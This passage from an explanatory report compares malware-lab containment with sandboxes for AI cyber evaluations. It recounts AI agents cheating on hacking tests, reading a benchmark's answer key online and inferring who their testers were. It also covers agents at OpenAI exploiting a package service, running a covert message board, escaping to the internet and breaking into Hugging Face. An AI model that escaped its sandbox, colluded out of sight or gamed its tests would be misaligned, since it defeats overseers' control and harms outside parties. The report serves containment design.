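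Press accounts were more alarming. According to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026), the newspaper Nikkei had seen internal army documents that described the same malware on six of eight drives, which had been plugged into more than 50 computers. Nearly half of those computers handled classified data. Nikkei also linked the malware to a Chinese hacking group, which the ministry has not confirmed. The ministry's and Nikkei's accounts may differ partly over what counts as spreading, since an infected drive can be plugged into a computer without infecting it. According to Nikkei, the malware was discovered because a soldier reported a slow computer, not through a routine scan.

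### What each control would have stopped

Organisations put several kinds of control on these transfers, and the cases give some idea of how much each is worth.

The simplest controls on transfers are rules about media: which drives people may use, in which machines, and for what. They reduce the number of crossings, but they depend on people obeying them even when busy. The Japanese army already banned privately owned drives, but once this drive was in the register, a colleague who checked would have taken it for an official one. The Pentagon went further in November 2008 and banned thumb drives across the department. Officers who depended on the drives objected strongly, and the department later lifted part of the ban after adding other protections. A total ban is probably the most effective media rule, but people still need the data, so the ban tends to last only until somebody provides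 another way to move it.

A scanning station is a separate computer that checks a drive for malware before it crosses the air gap. It works well against malware that someone has already identified. F-Secure had analysed agent.btz four months before the NSA found it, so an up-to-date scan might have caught some of the infected drives, depending on when they crossed. A scan would not have caught Stuxnet in its first year. Symantec's products began to detect the worm in July 2010, just over a year after the first infection in the company's records. In Japan, staff skipped the scan even though the rules required one at every use. A machine that rejects any drive without a fresh scan record would not leave that choice to staff.

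One-way hardware can replace some of the drives. An inward-only link can deliver updates while letting nothing out. It would have defeated the frameworks in ESET's review whose only function was to send information back, but not Stuxnet, which needed no reply. An outward-only link can send logs to the people monitoring them, and hostile code can't enter through it. Most organisations eventually need to move data both ways, and two one-way links running in opposite directions can amount to an ordinary connection. An inward-only link also can't carry requests from the machines inside, so somebody has to choose in advance what to send them. The package service in OpenAI's July incident, by contrast, answered such requests.

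Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to agree to each transfer. This helps against a single insider, which makes it the most relevant control for ESET's offline frameworks, and against someone cutting corners. It helps much less when an infected drive looks fine, because the second person can't see the malware either. Neither approver would have had much reason to question a drive from the Itami register, for example. A second approver who signs off dozens of transfers a day may also stop looking.

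Logs of who moved what, when, and on which drive help investigators find out what happened after a breach, though they don't prevent one. The lack of such logs hampered investigators in both military cases. US investigators gave up looking for the first infected drive because the search was too complicated, and the Japanese army could not establish where its drive had come from. The army now plans to record the source of every drive in the register and to check for malware at each use. Japan's government also ordered an audit of USB use in local governments, according to *Japan to Launch Nationwide Audit After Malware-Infested USB Breach in China-Linked Case* (Seo, 2026).

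None of these controls deals with someone who deliberately misuses legitimate access. Nakashima points out that the defences built after agent.btz did not prevent a mass of classified documents from reaching WikiLeaks, a leak that prosecutors attributed to an Army intelligence analyst.

### The cases nobody has found

In the public record, attacks have crossed air gaps mostly on transfers that people needed for their work. Often, though, the work was legitimate but the particular drive was not, as in Japan and probably in the café story. In the offline frameworks, an accomplice may have had no legitimate reason to use a drive at all.

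The more serious problem is that somebody had to discover all of these attacks. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' machines, and ESET acknowledges that air-gapped machines send no such reports. The companies are therefore more likely to notice an attack that also infects ordinary online computers, as the connected frameworks do. They might see no trace of an attack that arrived inside new equipment, for example. ESET's definition narrows the sample further because it covers only malware with a hidden channel for sending information back across the gap to the attacker. It excludes a program that destroyed something inside the gap and sent nothing back.

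Three of ESET's 17 frameworks provide a partial check on this bias. ESET knew of them only from the Vault 7 leaks of US Central Intelligence Agency documents and had never found a sample of any of them, so their discovery did not depend on detection by a security product. All three also used USB drives. If half of all undiscovered frameworks crossed by some other route, the chance of three random ones all using USB drives would be one in eight. But these three were not chosen at random. They came from a single agency that may have had its own habits, so the check is weaker than that figure suggests.

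The record also comes from networks where people were using drives. Attackers presumably take the easiest route, and if an organisation closed it, they might put more effort into equipment, suppliers or staff. ESET recommends dealing with what known malware has done before the theoretical methods, and the evidence supports that order. The evidence doesn't show that a network without drives would be safe. It also doesn't show how often air gaps fail, because nobody publishes a count of the isolated networks that attackers tried and failed to reach.

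## Malware laboratories and the choice between realism and isolation

A malware laboratory deliberately brings in the software that an air gap is meant to keep out, because running a hostile program is often the best way to learn what it does. The analyst has to stop the program from harming anyone else while leaving it free enough to behave normally. These aims conflict mainly over network access, and AI evaluators now face much the same problem.

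### How a malware sandbox works

The analyst starts with a disposable machine, usually a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running as software on a real one. The analyst saves a snapshot of its clean state, runs the malware for a set time, and records what the program does to the machine and sends over the network. The analyst then restores the snapshot so the next sample starts on a clean machine.

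*Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) advises giving recording tools higher privileges than the malware, because a program with equal privileges could tamper with the record. One way to do this is to run the malware in a virtual machine and monitor it from the software that runs that machine.

Some malware checks for signs of a virtual machine or analysis tools and stops if it finds them. Analysts can remove the signs or run the malware on real hardware. *GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes a malware "farm" that included small physical computers for this reason. The farm's software could wipe and reinstall one of them in about six minutes.

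A short time limit lets a laboratory examine more samples and gives each one less time to do harm, but it misses programs that act slowly. GQ caught 66 different worms in early 2006, and three of them took more than five minutes on average to spread to another machine. An AI evaluator can't shorten tests as much, because the hardest hacking tasks take an agent many hours.

### What malware does without a network

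Much malware does nothing an analyst can learn from when it runs on an isolated machine. Some programs are little more than a loader that downloads the rest of the code. Others wait for orders from a command-and-control server, the computer criminals use to direct infected machines. Stuxnet carried its instructions with it because its makers expected an air gap, but most criminals can assume their victims are online.

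Deng, Shi and Mirkovic (2017), in *Understanding Malware's Network Behaviors using Fantasm*, measured how outside access affects malware's network activity. They ran each of 2,994 samples for five minutes with all outside traffic blocked and for five minutes with some of it allowed. Only 1,737 samples used the network, and 1,354 of those (78 per cent) opened more connections when some outside traffic was allowed.

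The 78 per cent figure excludes samples that never used the network, and the share of all samples is 45 per cent. The experiment also counted connections rather than what an analyst would learn from them. A program that gets an answer to its first request will often make a second, which may yield nothing new. Still, complete isolation changed the behaviour of most samples that used the network, so an analyst who relied on isolation would often have seen different behaviour from what victims see.

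### From no network to filtered contact

The simplest choice is no network, which also protects outsiders best. This is enough when the analyst only wants to know what a program does to the files on one machine.

An imitation internet consists of servers inside the laboratory that answer as real ones would. In Fantasm, Deng and colleagues' system, a fake file server accepted any username and password, and if the malware requested a file, the server made one up with the right file extension. A fake mail server accepted every message. The NSA's SIMNET similarly imitated the internet for the people in its exercise. Imitation works when researchers can predict the answer, so it can't supply a criminal's next order to the malware.

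Analysts can also redirect an attack to a decoy, a laboratory machine that takes the place of the intended victim. Decoys are particularly useful for studying worms, because the analyst can watch a worm spread from one decoy to the next without letting anything out of the laboratory. The practice targets in an AI hacking test are also decoys, although testers usually send the agent to them directly instead of redirecting its attacks.

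The riskiest of these options is filtered contact with the real internet. Fantasm dropped a connection if the malware did not seem to need it. If the malware did need it and the laboratory could fake the reply, a fake server answered. Fantasm let traffic out only when the reply was impossible to fake and the connection looked low-risk. It also ended the run of any sample that made too many connections without getting a reply, which is a sign of scanning or flooding. Fantasm ran on DETER, the testbed behind the two-constraint method, using its facility for risky experiments.

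The weak point of this scheme was ordinary web traffic, which Fantasm treated as low-risk and let out. Deng and colleagues note that a web connection may carry an attack and that a single attack can do damage. They received no complaints in twelve weeks, and none of the 203 blacklists they checked included their address. This is fairly good evidence that the samples sent little spam and flooded nobody with traffic, since people notice those things. It is weaker evidence that the samples didn't break into anyone's system, since a victim might never discover a quiet break-in or might blame it on someone else.

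### How GQ decided what to let through

Kreibich and colleagues had run GQ for six years when they described it. Each infected machine had its own virtual network, and all traffic went through a central gateway. When a machine opened a connection, the gateway sent the details to a "containment server", which chose among six actions. It could let the connection through, slow it down, drop it, send it to a different destination, divert it to a server in the laboratory, or rewrite its contents. When rewriting, the server could, for example, change which file the malware requested and then reply that no such file existed.

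In an earlier version, the gateway contained the rules, and the staff had to interrupt the whole system to change them. Moving the decisions to a separate server let the staff adjust one experiment's rules while the other experiments kept running.

GQ's analysts first ran each new sample with no outside access. A "sink" server accepted whatever the malware sent without giving a meaningful reply, and the analysts studied those attempts to work out what each connection was for. They then allowed the narrowest traffic they believed was safe, ran the sample again, and repeated this until only the command connection reached the internet. If the malware fetched its orders over the web, they might allow only requests that closely resembled those fetches, not all web traffic. GQ was stricter than Fantasm in this respect.

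GQ needed to let very little traffic out. An activity report for the spam program Grum lists 682 connections to its command server, which GQ let through, and 144,997 attempts to send mail, which GQ diverted to a fake mail server. Less than half of one per cent of the connections reached the outside, and Grum kept producing the spam the researchers wanted to study.

Starting from zero access also protected people from attacks the analysts had not expected. In 2008 the team was studying Storm, a network of infected computers, some of which relayed messages for the others. Articles at the time often said the relays did no harm themselves. GQ allowed the relays' command traffic and sent everything else to the sink, where the team found attempts to log in to other people's sites and plant malicious code in their pages. A looser policy based on those articles would have let the attacks through.

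At least one of the team's own exceptions caused trouble. A spam program called Waledac became inactive when it didn't receive the greeting that Google's mail server normally sends, so in 2009 the team let a single test message go to Google. Google recognised a distinctive phrase in the message and reported it, and a blacklist of spam sources then listed the team's machines. The team stopped allowing even test messages, and upgraded its fake mail server to collect the real greeting from outside and pass it on to the malware.

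GQ had other limits. Its designers assumed that malware could not break out of a virtual machine. Writing policies took a lot of manual work, and the designers had no tool for verifying that a policy worked as intended. The group behind another system, Botlab, stopped analysing new samples because it thought that even a harmless-looking command message could cause infected computers elsewhere to send harmful traffic. Kreibich and colleagues argued instead that tight containment could guarantee safety as long as analysts could tell command traffic from attacks, even if it sometimes stopped the malware from working. This is a good answer for attacks sent from the laboratory, but it doesn't fully address the Botlab group's worry about how other machines respond.

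### WannaCry and the unregistered address

An imitation internet can also fail by answering requests that the real internet would not. On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded payment, spread through Britain's National Health Service and many other organisations. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins ran a sample and saw it look up a web address that nobody had registered. He registered it to track the infections, as he had done with thousands of other addresses.

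Doing so stopped the outbreak. WannaCry tried to connect to that address before encrypting anything, and shut down if the connection succeeded. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins's own account, describes how he confirmed this. The sample did nothing while the address was reachable, but it encrypted his test machine when he blocked the address there.

Hutchins came to believe that WannaCry's check was a badly designed way to detect sandboxes. Some sandboxes answer every lookup, even for addresses that don't exist. A reply from an unregistered address would therefore indicate a sandbox, and the malware would quit before an analyst learned much. The malware Necurs looks up five random addresses for the same purpose. WannaCry used one fixed address, so once Hutchins registered it, every infected computer with a working connection looked like a sandbox.

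Others thought that the worm's authors had added a kill switch in case it spread too far. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither explanation satisfactory. Researchers routinely register addresses that malware contacts, so the authors should have expected someone to do it quickly. There were also much better ways to build either a kill switch or a sandbox check. The objection is weaker if the authors were careless, as Hutchins had roughly suggested. Without an explanation from the authors, the question remains open.

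Whatever the reason for the check, an analyst using a sandbox that answered every lookup would have seen the program do nothing. A good simulation of the internet therefore has to reproduce the real one's failures, including failed lookups.

After Hutchins registered the address, WannaCry shut down on the real internet as if it were running in a simulation. The agents in Irregular's tests also mistook the real internet for a simulation, but an agent that believes it is in a simulation has reason to keep attacking.

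### How rarely researchers described their precautions

Rossow and colleagues reviewed 36 academic papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware, 14 of them from leading security conferences. They assessed whether the experiments used correct data, were realistic, gave readers enough detail, and avoided harming others.

"Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments" asks researchers, for safety, to contain the malware they study and to describe how they did it. At a minimum, an experiment should redirect spam and attempted infections, and detect and suppress floods of traffic. The resulting paper should explain how these measures might have affected the results and, ideally, report any breaches of containment.

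This criterion applied to 28 of the papers, and only six met it. About 20 did not say whether they used containment, and the other two said they deliberately used none. Papers from the leading conferences did only slightly better, with three of 11 meeting the criterion.

Some of the researchers who did not mention precautions may well have taken them. The reviewers relied on the papers and related reports and did not ask the authors, though they gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Two of GQ's designers, Kreibich and Vern Paxson, helped write the review, so its standard unsurprisingly resembles GQ's practice. Still, readers of the 20 papers could not tell whether the experiments were safe or how any containment had changed the results.

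In three-quarters of the papers that Rossow and colleagues reviewed, the malware had internet access, which they thought made experiments significantly more realistic. They wanted researchers to combine access with containment, rather than isolate the malware, and to report both. The same information would help anyone reading the results of an AI hacking test, since what the agent could reach affects both how dangerous the test is and what the score means.

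### The worm at Xerox

Programs can also get out of control when nobody intends any harm. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, which had more than 100 networked computers. Many stood idle at night, so Shoch and Hupp wrote programs, which they called worms, that spread across the idle machines to share a computation. To reassure colleagues, they left out the software needed to write to a disk, so a worm could not damage anyone's files.

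One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running. By morning dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm loaded itself again and crashed it. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted while moving between machines. They could not tell which machines were still running the worm, and some were in locked rooms.

Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop, a separate program that stopped every copy of the worm by sending a message over the network. This left about 100 dead machines around the building, which people could not restart remotely. They later added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew too large.

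The ban on writing to disks was a good precaution because it held even when the worm malfunctioned. The emergency stop was less reliable because it depended on the worm's own code to respond to the message, and the corruption could have damaged that part of the code too. For both hostile programs and AI agents, it is safer to cut off or reset the machine from outside.

### Whether AI tests need the real internet

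Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company's account of its own failures, argues that controlled internet access is "at times critical" because real attackers use the internet. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, similarly said in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that a test should come as close as possible to the threat it is meant to measure. Like a test run with the classifiers on, a sealed test could make a model look weaker than it is, and its developer might then release the model with too few safeguards.

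After OpenAI's July incident, several experts told Alspach that the most capable models may need a completely sealed environment anyway, because the usual network restrictions had not held (*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Others would decide case by case. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* tells testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its network access, and warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. Anthropic's default for outside testers allows only the connection to the model, so anyone who wants more access has to justify it. The UK institute, AISI, had given its agents internet access to match an attacker's tools, but its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since tightened that access.

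A measurement like the Fantasm experiment, comparing agents on the same tasks with and without a connection, would strengthen the case for access. Irregular's account does not include how much scores fall without one. In the scenario it describes in most detail, the prompt gave the agent internal addresses for a simulated target, and agents stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. That test, at least, does not seem to have needed real targets.

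Isolation can make a score too low, but a higher score with internet access would not prove that the test had become more realistic, because the agent might have found the answers online. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes a test of the Chinese model Kimi by a US firm, Frontier Security. The sandbox blocked most of the web but left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable so that the agent could install software. Kimi downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answer key. Evaluators at NIST have used AI reviewers to flag any internet search in a transcript as possible cheating, for a person to check.

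In one way, the internet is easier to imitate for an AI agent than for malware. A laboratory can't predict what a criminal will order malware to do next, but much of what an AI agent looks up during an attack is public documentation and software, which an evaluator can copy in advance. Evaluators can also build realistic targets. The UK institute's practice network, Zero Energy, imitates a company with hardened defences and no planted route for an attack. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. Very recent information is harder to imitate, as is the mass of details about real people and companies that an attacker can search.

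A malware laboratory has to make its network look real because some samples stop running otherwise. An evaluator can instead tell the agent that the network is closed, which services are missing, and that everything it can reach is a permitted target, provided someone has checked that this is true. Telling the agent might change how it behaves, so this approach suits tests of what the agent can do better than tests of what it would choose to do.

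If a test still needs the live internet, GQ's method of allowing one kind of connection at a time will be harder to apply. The method worked because a malware sample's command traffic usually looked much the same from run to run and was easy to distinguish from its attacks. An agent writes new requests each time, and it may use the same kind of web request to read a manual and to attack a website. Kreibich and colleagues expected their approach to reach its limit when command and attack traffic became too mixed to separate, and an agent's traffic may already be close to that point. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which also leaves little time to refine a policy by hand over repeated runs.

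These difficulties favour starting with copied material and decoys, and opening a live connection only when the evaluator can name something important that the copies lack. Irregular has said it will discuss standards for internet access in a white paper, as CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* also reported. The company does not appear to have published the paper by early December 2026.

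## The sandbox around an AI agent

A malware analyst puts the whole hostile program inside the sandbox, but an AI model usually stays outside, on its developer's servers. Software therefore has to carry the model's commands into the sandbox and the output back, hundreds of times during a long test run.

### From the model to the scorer

Inspect, an open-source testing program from the UK institute, is a good example of the usual set-up because many other evaluators use it. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025), the institute helped three of them adopt its sandboxes: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing organisation Apollo Research, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do.

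Inspect runs on the evaluator's own machine and relays commands and output between the model and the sandbox. The sandbox needs no connection to the model, so the evaluator can keep the access key outside it. If an agent does need credentials, *Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived ones that operators can revoke quickly.

AISI regards this layout as a security advantage because Inspect initiates everything that happens in the sandbox. Inspect does initiate each command, but a command can start a program that the agent wrote, and Inspect doesn't control what that program does next. Inspect also has to read the output that the sandbox returns. The institute acknowledged that an agent might one day use that output to attack Inspect itself, which has more access than anything in the sandbox.

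Inside the sandbox, one machine holds the agent's files and tools, and others act as practice targets. The machines are usually simulated. Each run gets its own copies, so one agent can't spoil another's test. Inspect deletes the copies when the test finishes, but an evaluator can turn off deletion to examine what an agent left behind.

Network settings decide which of these machines can reach each other and whether any can reach the internet. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a chapter of the Inspect manual, explains that an evaluator who supplies no settings gets a sandbox with no network. But a test with several machines needs a custom configuration, which completely replaces the automatic one. Docker, the software that runs the machines, then allows outbound internet access unless a line in the new configuration forbids it. The manual warns evaluators about this and describes an internal network that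 connects the agent only to its targets.

Some tools don't run in the sandbox, so its network settings don't affect them. A web search, for instance, may run on the model developer's servers. METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the manual for its testing platform, advises evaluators to treat such a tool as internet access and leave it off in high-risk tests. Operators can set the platform to reject requests for these tools. The rejection message doesn't name the setting that would allow them, because the model under test may read the message.

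The scorer also runs outside the sandbox, which makes it harder for an agent to change its own score. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes two ways to score an agent's progress on tasks too long for a single flag to show it: dividing the task into checkpoints, or having an automatic grader read the log.

A protected scorer can still reward a correct answer that the agent got in a forbidden way. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that every model it examined had tried to cheat on some of its hacking tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The institute counted any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action as cheating, so many of these attempts may have stayed inside the sandbox.

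### Containers and virtual machines

The machines in a sandbox are usually containers or virtual machines. Both let a program run as though it had a computer to itself, but they differ in what they share with the host computer. The most important difference is whether they share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware for every program.

Programs in a container share the host computer's kernel, which limits what they can see of the machine. Anyone who takes over that kernel controls everything running on it, so one serious flaw in it can expose the computer and all its other containers.

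A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To escape, it has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

Containers are popular because they start quickly and use little memory, which helps when a test needs hundreds of them. As compromises, METR offers gVisor, a program that stands in for the kernel and handles the container's requests so that they don't reach the real kernel directly, and microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. Docker is best known for containers, but its *Isolation layers* describes a product that puts each AI coding agent in a microVM, so the company evidently doesn't consider an ordinary container sufficient for this purpose.

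METR's stronger barriers can't give an agent a graphics processor, the kind of chip used for AI work, so a machine that needs one has to run as an ordinary container. Recording what happens inside a barrier can also slow programs down more than the barrier itself does. One of METR's microVM set-ups records every program before letting it start. In a trial that started programs one after another, it started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 on a microVM that didn't wait for the record. The difference disappeared when 64 such trials ran at once, so waiting for the record would mainly slow an agent that does one thing at a time.

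Virtual machines cannot be relied on to contain an agent either. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports that the company's strongest models escaped hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet when set to attack the company's own containment. Evaluators testing a leading model can therefore no longer assume, as the designers of the GQ malware farm could, that what they are testing will not break out of a virtual machine.

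### Matching the sandbox to the test

The UK guidance of August 2025 divides isolation into three parts, which an evaluator can set separately. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from escaping to or damaging the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can reach.

Testing whether a model can explain a software flaw may require no tools, while testing whether it can exploit the flaw requires code and a target, but usually no internet access. AISI provides software for different levels of risk: Docker containers for getting started, a system for managing large groups of containers, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. A senior person responsible for the risk and a technical lead decide which to use in each case.

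At the time, UK AISI's main concern was that agents would accidentally damage its infrastructure, though it was also running tests that asked agents to escape. Its July 2026 test had strong host isolation, which no agent tried to defeat, but almost no network isolation. Its other tests already had detailed network controls. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Matching protection to risk was probably a sound method, but evaluators have to reassess the risk for each new model, even when the test hasn't changed.

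METR reduces the choice to two main levels. At "standard", the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's own files can enable internet access. At "strict", the sandbox runs on gVisor or a microVM, and only the person launching the test can grant network access. If the platform can't apply a strict control, it doesn't start the test. Forgetting a permission at this level makes the sandbox too closed, unlike the missing line in a Docker configuration, which leaves it too open.

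METR's default is "standard", but the installation's operator can change it. METR also points out that isolation limits where an agent can go but not what it does there, and recommends that a person approve the agent's actions during high-risk runs.

The three-part scheme doesn't cover the information inside the sandbox. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. None of this required data to leave the sandbox. An agent that knows who is testing it may behave differently, and if it escapes, it has a better idea of where to look.

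### The institute's practice networks

A typical capture-the-flag task consists of a few containers on a network where every machine can reach every other. It takes few resources to run, but it leaves out most of the work of attacking a company, such as exploring a network, following false leads, and using something found on one machine to get into another. In February 2025, Ghanem, who worked on the institute's tests, explained that it had begun building its own cyber ranges because existing ones mostly trained people in particular skills and gave them an artificially narrow choice of actions. Ghanem also thought realistic ranges were scarce because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks.

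The institute runs its ranges as virtual machines on dedicated servers. Containers were a poor fit because the designers wanted Windows machines, internal firewalls and realistic monitoring. Virtual machines also let them install outdated, vulnerable software fairly safely.

The 32-step corporate attack takes place on a range called "The Last Ones", which has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network. The institute estimated in one publication that a human expert would need 14 hours for this attack, and in another that it would take roughly 20, so these estimates are rough. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

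*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It measures their budgets in tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, averaged 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, and the newest, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. No model got past the third step on the industrial range.

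Within months, the best models could complete the corporate range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the industrial attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than in the earlier published result.

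The institute then tested models whose files anyone can download and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The best of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, got about as far through the corporate attack as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which did less well.

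These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so completing one is weaker evidence of danger to well-defended companies than breaking into the hardened Zero Energy range.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved scores by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do therefore have good reason to let it run longer, but this also gives the agent more time to explore the sandbox's boundaries.

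### Why few tests have an air gap

An air gap would have to enclose the model as well. An outside evaluator usually can't arrange that, because the developer keeps the model's files and allows access only over a network. Those files are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and sending an unreleased model to every testing firm would create a serious risk of theft.

Anyone with enough computing power can avoid this obstacle by running a downloadable model on a closed network, and AISI's June 2026 guide to its infrastructure covers hosting the largest ones. A developer can also isolate its own models, and OpenAI has moved some of its training and testing to offline environments. The difficulty is greatest for independent tests of unreleased closed models, whose abilities are often the least well known.

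Another obstacle is that an agent may decide mid-attack that it needs a tool nobody installed, which is why the UK institute had opened the internet in its July test. Inspect supports machines with no connection. The evaluator prepares the practice machines and Inspect's own components in advance, and Inspect checks that they are present before the first run. But the evaluator can't predict every tool an agent will need, so they would also need a large local library of public software.

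Evaluators also have to do a lot of testing in little time. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to test a new model and at least one older model for comparison. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its release and now sometimes get as little as five days.

Suppose an evaluator has to finish 3,000 five-hour runs in 72 hours. About 208 would have to run at once. If each used a range the size of "The Last Ones", the evaluator would need more than 4,000 simulated machines. The NATO exercise Locked Shields has a dedicated team to manage about that many. This example is invented, and most tests use fewer machines, but evaluators rely on shared computing because they can expand it for a few days to meet this kind of demand. An isolated site would need enough equipment for its busiest week, and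 someone would have to carry in every correction to a faulty test.

The deadlines are the easiest of these obstacles to remove, because developers set them. An evaluator could also build a closed site once and use it for many models. Access to the model is the hardest problem, but an evaluator who can't solve it can still close every other route.

Public examples of AI hacking tests on closed or classified networks are scarce, and a government that ran one on a classified network would have little reason to announce it. Inspect's instructions for air-gapped machines suggest that its designers expect some people to run it on them, but they don't name any users. NATO's Crossed Swords included agents, but it was a training exercise rather than a test of what a model could do.

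### Compared with a military range and a malware laboratory

The table compares the usual AI set-up with the older practices. The military column combines the National Cyber Range, its prototype and the NSA's 2017 exercise, and the malware column mostly describes GQ.

| | AI evaluation sandbox | Military range | Malware laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Container or virtual machine, with network settings | Separate physical machines and a controlled switch, or a private network between sites | Virtual or small physical machine behind a central gateway |
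| Reset | Software deletes the sandbox after the test | Staff wipe the equipment after the event | Software restores a clean copy or reinstalls the machine |
| Outside contact | Relayed connection to the model, often software downloads, sometimes the internet | Simulated internet, and links to other ranges | None at first, then selected connections |
| Simultaneous subjects | Often hundreds of agents | Several experiments or teams | Many samples, each on its own network |
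| Staff watching | Often nobody during the run, with a review of transcripts afterwards | Control staff, and a liaison for each team until 22:00 | Analysts study the traffic and adjust the rules between runs |

An AI evaluation has far more subjects per staff member than a military exercise does. With 208 agents running at once, ten people would each have to follow about 20, day and night.

Malware laboratories also handle large numbers of samples with few staff. They do it by writing rules after a few runs, but agents behave too inconsistently for that to work. Irregular found actions against real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, someone who carefully read 100 complete transcripts would have at most about a 1 per cent chance of seeing such an action.

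## A permitted software service becomes the way out: OpenAI, July 2026

The sandboxes OpenAI used for hacking tests in July 2026 had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal package service that had one. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

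This is probably the best documented containment break of 2026, because both companies and a group of outside investigators have published accounts of it. OpenAI's fullest accounts are a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published on the same day in August.

### What the sandbox allowed

Each run had its own container, where the agent could use a command line and write programs. OpenAI controlled network access from outside the container, so an agent could not get online just by changing its own settings. For these tests, the network rules allowed the agent only to install software through the package service.

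The service was partly a safety measure, because without it every container would have had to contact public software libraries directly. OpenAI had also tested the sandbox before relying on it.

But all the runs shared the service, and many used the same login. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that the service did not keep its users' activity separate. An agent could see traces of other agents' work and leave something for them to find. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but the service gave them a possible way to communicate as well as a possible route to the internet.

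The main test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent must produce a working attack that captures a flag. The instructions told agents to use only that vulnerability and warned that other methods would fail. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days.

### Warnings before the restart

The first signs of trouble appeared during training rather than testing. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents, but its sandbox had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed, but it left a file there.

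Four days later, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes like this and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. At this stage the agents could exchange messages with the login OpenAI had given them, without needing to exploit a flaw.

By 26 May agents had also reached the internet through the service. Around the same time an internal team noticed some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. The leaders who handled the later security incident did not know about the board or its importance.

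On 26 June agents running ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other systems. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Heavy agent activity continued for another week, until it knocked the service out late on 4 July. Staff investigated the outage, discovered that agents had taken control of the service, and took it offline. They rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login from new runs, and blocked the flaw they had found. As a side effect, the rebuild erased the message board. Hacking tests restarted on 7 July.

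### From the restart to Hugging Face

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt service. By that evening, agents had set up a new message board. They had found other flaws in the service, so the repair kept them off the internet for less than a day after testing resumed.

On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running for a similar hacking test, which gave them a more convenient base on the internet. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials already exposed online and posted them on the board.

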